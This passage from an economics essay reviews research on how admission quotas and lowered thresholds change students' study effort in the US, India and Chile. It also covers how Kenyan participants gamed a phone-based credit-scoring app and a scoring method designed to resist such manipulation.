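The computer also behaved like the myopic employers in the models of repeated rounds. Under the quota, it updated its belief about the group after every round to match the share that had just invested, up to the advantaged group's level, so the students' extra investment changed their incentive. When 46% of the group is qualified, employers can fill the quota with fewer people who failed the test. An unqualified worker's chance of the job is then about 70% instead of 80%, and the incentive to invest rises from 20 points to 30. That makes some of the extra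 investment worthwhile, but not all.

The estimates also suggest that in the worsening version, investment rose after the quota ended, whereas in Irvine it fell when the subsidy ended. These results are compatible because a quota that gives jobs to people who fail the test gives them less reason to qualify, so removing it can raise investment. In the Irvine game, removing the subsidy made a job less likely and training therefore less worthwhile.

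### How a lower threshold affects study effort

Most of the field evidence comes from preferences in college admissions. These preferences are closer to requiring equal acceptance rates than equal error rates, but the evidence shows whether young people respond when the threshold changes.

In the models, a lower threshold can lead a student to study more or less, depending on how far the student is from it. Suppose studying adds 10 points to a student's score, and luck adds or subtracts up to 10 more, with every amount equally likely. A preference lowers the threshold from 70 to 60.

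| Score without studying, before luck | How much studying adds to the chance of admission at 70 | At 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 points | 25 points |
| 55 | 25 points | 50 points |
| 65 | 50 points | 25 points |
| 75 | 25 points | 0 points |

Students at 45 and 55 now have more reason to study, and students at 65 and 75 have less. The average effect depends on how many students are in each position.

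Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, found this pattern in a randomised experiment with American schoolchildren in grades five to eight. They paid students according to their rank in a mathematics exam and tracked how much they practised on a website. The experiment paired adjacent grades, and the younger students were the disadvantaged group because they had studied mathematics for a year less. Some students competed against both grades, while others competed only within their own grade for a proportional share of the prizes. When prizes were reserved for their grade, most of the younger students studied more and did better, but the most able of them did worse.

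There was no single threshold in this contest, because the prizes differed in value. *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2020), a companion paper on the theory, attributes the result to the strength of the competition. Strong rivals discourage students who are too far behind to catch up. Reserving prizes removes those rivals, so most of the younger students have more to gain from studying, while the best of them can win a good prize with less work.

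Random assignment makes this convincing evidence that the rule caused the change. But children competing for cash in one exam may not behave like teenagers deciding over several years whether to aim for college.

Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024), in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, studied a Supreme Court ruling that allowed affirmative action to return in three states. National data on the SAT, a college entrance test, showed positive effects for both white and minority students. In Texas, racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. The minority students who improved there were mostly in the top half of the test-score distribution, where the policy most increased the return on studying.

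This is consistent with the decline among the most able children in the mathematics contest. Selective colleges have high thresholds, so many students in the top half were probably still below them, like the students at 45 and 55 in the table. Those in the bottom half may have been too far below the thresholds for the change to matter. But the ruling wasn't a randomized experiment, so the result depends on separating its effects from other changes in those states at the time.

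India reserves college places and government jobs for disadvantaged groups. Khanna (2020), in *Does Affirmative Action Incentivize Schooling?*, compared eligible groups with ineligible ones, children who were different ages when the policy began, and states that applied it to different degrees. The policy kept the average minority student in school about 0.8 years longer. Cassan (2019), in *Affirmative action, education and gender*, studied the Scheduled Castes, the official name for castes at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy, and found gains mainly in literacy and secondary schooling.

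Someone who has left school can't use a reserved college place, so the Indian policy rewarded staying in school. How long to stay is a different decision from how hard to study. A student who expects an easier route into college might stay in school longer but work less while there, and a count of school years would reflect only the extra time in school.

### When students misjudge their chances

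In Chile, a college admissions preference reduced study effort. Tincani, Kosse and Miglino (2026), in *Beliefs and the Incentive Effects of Preferential College Admissions*, followed 9,006 students from 128 disadvantaged high schools, half of which the government had chosen at random for a programme called PACE. PACE guaranteed a place at a selective college to students whose grades over four years put them in the top 15% of their school. These students had to sit the national entrance exam, but their score didn't affect the guaranteed place. Everyone could still apply through the usual route, which depended mainly on the exam.

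In the first year after high school, 8.5% of students from the control schools enrolled at a selective college, and PACE raised this share by 3 percentage points. By the fifth year, the difference in the share who had graduated or were still enrolled was 1.5 points.

But students in PACE schools also studied less in their last year of high school and scored 0.1 standard deviations lower on a mathematics test that the researchers gave them. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The estimate for test scores is only just statistically significant, while the one for effort, which comes from students' own reports, is a little more precise.

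The decline occurred among students of all abilities, even though almost all the gains in enrolment went to those who had been in the top 15% before the programme began. If students had judged their positions correctly, some of those just below the cut-off should have worked harder. Two of the four years of grades were already fixed when students heard about the programme, so a student who raised their grades by half a point for the remaining two years would have raised their four-year average by only a quarter of a point.

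Surveys suggested that overconfidence was another reason. Students overestimated both their ability and their rank, and the drop in effort was concentrated among those who believed they were well above the PACE cut-off. In the table, lowering the threshold gives a student at 55 more reason to study, but if that student thinks they are at 65, they see less reason and study less. Tincani and colleagues found no evidence that PACE had changed how schools taught or what students thought a degree was worth.

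Tincani and colleagues used a model fitted to the experiment to simulate telling students where they really stand, and found that it would reduce effort even further. Overconfidence had also encouraged some effort, because students believed they could get in by the usual route and finish a degree, and those who learned the truth about everything would see less point in working.

In the simulations, correcting only one of the students' mistaken beliefs worked better. Many students didn't think that effort in high school mattered for success at college, but in the model about three-quarters of the link between effort and staying in college is causal. Telling students this without correcting their optimism reduced the loss of effort and kept the gains in enrolment. This approach may be effective, but it means choosing which of a student's mistakes to correct, and nobody has yet tried it in a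 real school.

The lower effort may also help explain why the gain in enrolment shrank. Among students who had been in the top 15% and started at a selective college, 61% of those from PACE schools were still there or had graduated after five years, compared with 65% of those from control schools. But PACE also changed who went to college, and Tincani and colleagues couldn't rule that out as part of the explanation. Their model suggests that extending the guarantee beyond the top 15% would add more dropouts than students on course to graduate.

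Unlike the models of equal acceptance rates, PACE added places, so no other applicant lost a seat. The fall in effort therefore can't be a response to tougher competition for ordinary places. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how better-off students would react if a constraint raised their threshold.

### People gaming a score

These studies all involve tests and school records that people know well. Many lenders in developing countries now score borrowers on how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that imitated this scoring and tried it on 1,557 people in Kenya.

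The app recorded behaviour such as calls and text messages. The researchers first paid randomly chosen participants to do things like make more calls in a week or receive fewer texts, to find out how hard each behaviour was to change. Outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts easier than calls. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to manipulate than complicated ones, such as how much the length varied.

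Participants could then earn money if the app guessed that they were a certain kind of person. One message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner. Phone habits can help predict income, but making more calls doesn't make anyone richer, so changing those habits for the reward was gaming rather than improvement.

The researchers' scoring method anticipates these responses. They assume that the cost of faking a behaviour rises with the square of the change. If behaviours don't affect one another, each person then changes a behaviour by

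weight in the score ÷ difficulty of changing it.

If outgoing texts have a weight of 6 and a difficulty of 2, people send 3 more. If incoming calls have the same weight and a difficulty of 12, people arrange only half a call more. When everyone sends 3 extra texts, the lender can subtract 3. Predictions get worse when some people send 6 more and others none, because the number of texts is then less informative about income. The method therefore gives less weight to behaviours that people can easily fake. It fits the original data worse but predicts better once people respond.

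The new method worked better than standard scoring in the experiment. The researchers told only some participants how the score worked. Disclosure reduced the accuracy of the standard scores by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the new method. So people do respond to a scoring rule, and they respond more effectively when they understand it. Podimata points out that real applicants seldom know the full rule. This secrecy limits gaming but may also keep people from learning how to improve.

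Björkegren and colleagues cite evidence of the same behaviour outside experiments. In one study, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. They also mention a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons for saving money in a digital account. Saving could be gaming, but it could also make a borrower better able to repay. The app experiment can't show how people divide their efforts between gaming and improving, because it gave them nothing real to improve.

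It also didn't follow people through the full loop of scoring, response and retraining. Lenders often keep their rules secret and refit them from time to time as behaviour changes. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, this approach could perform badly, settle slowly or never settle. The Melbourne quota experiment came closer to testing the loop on people, because the computer revised its estimate after each of fifteen rounds, but that estimate was a single number and participants couldn't game their test scores.
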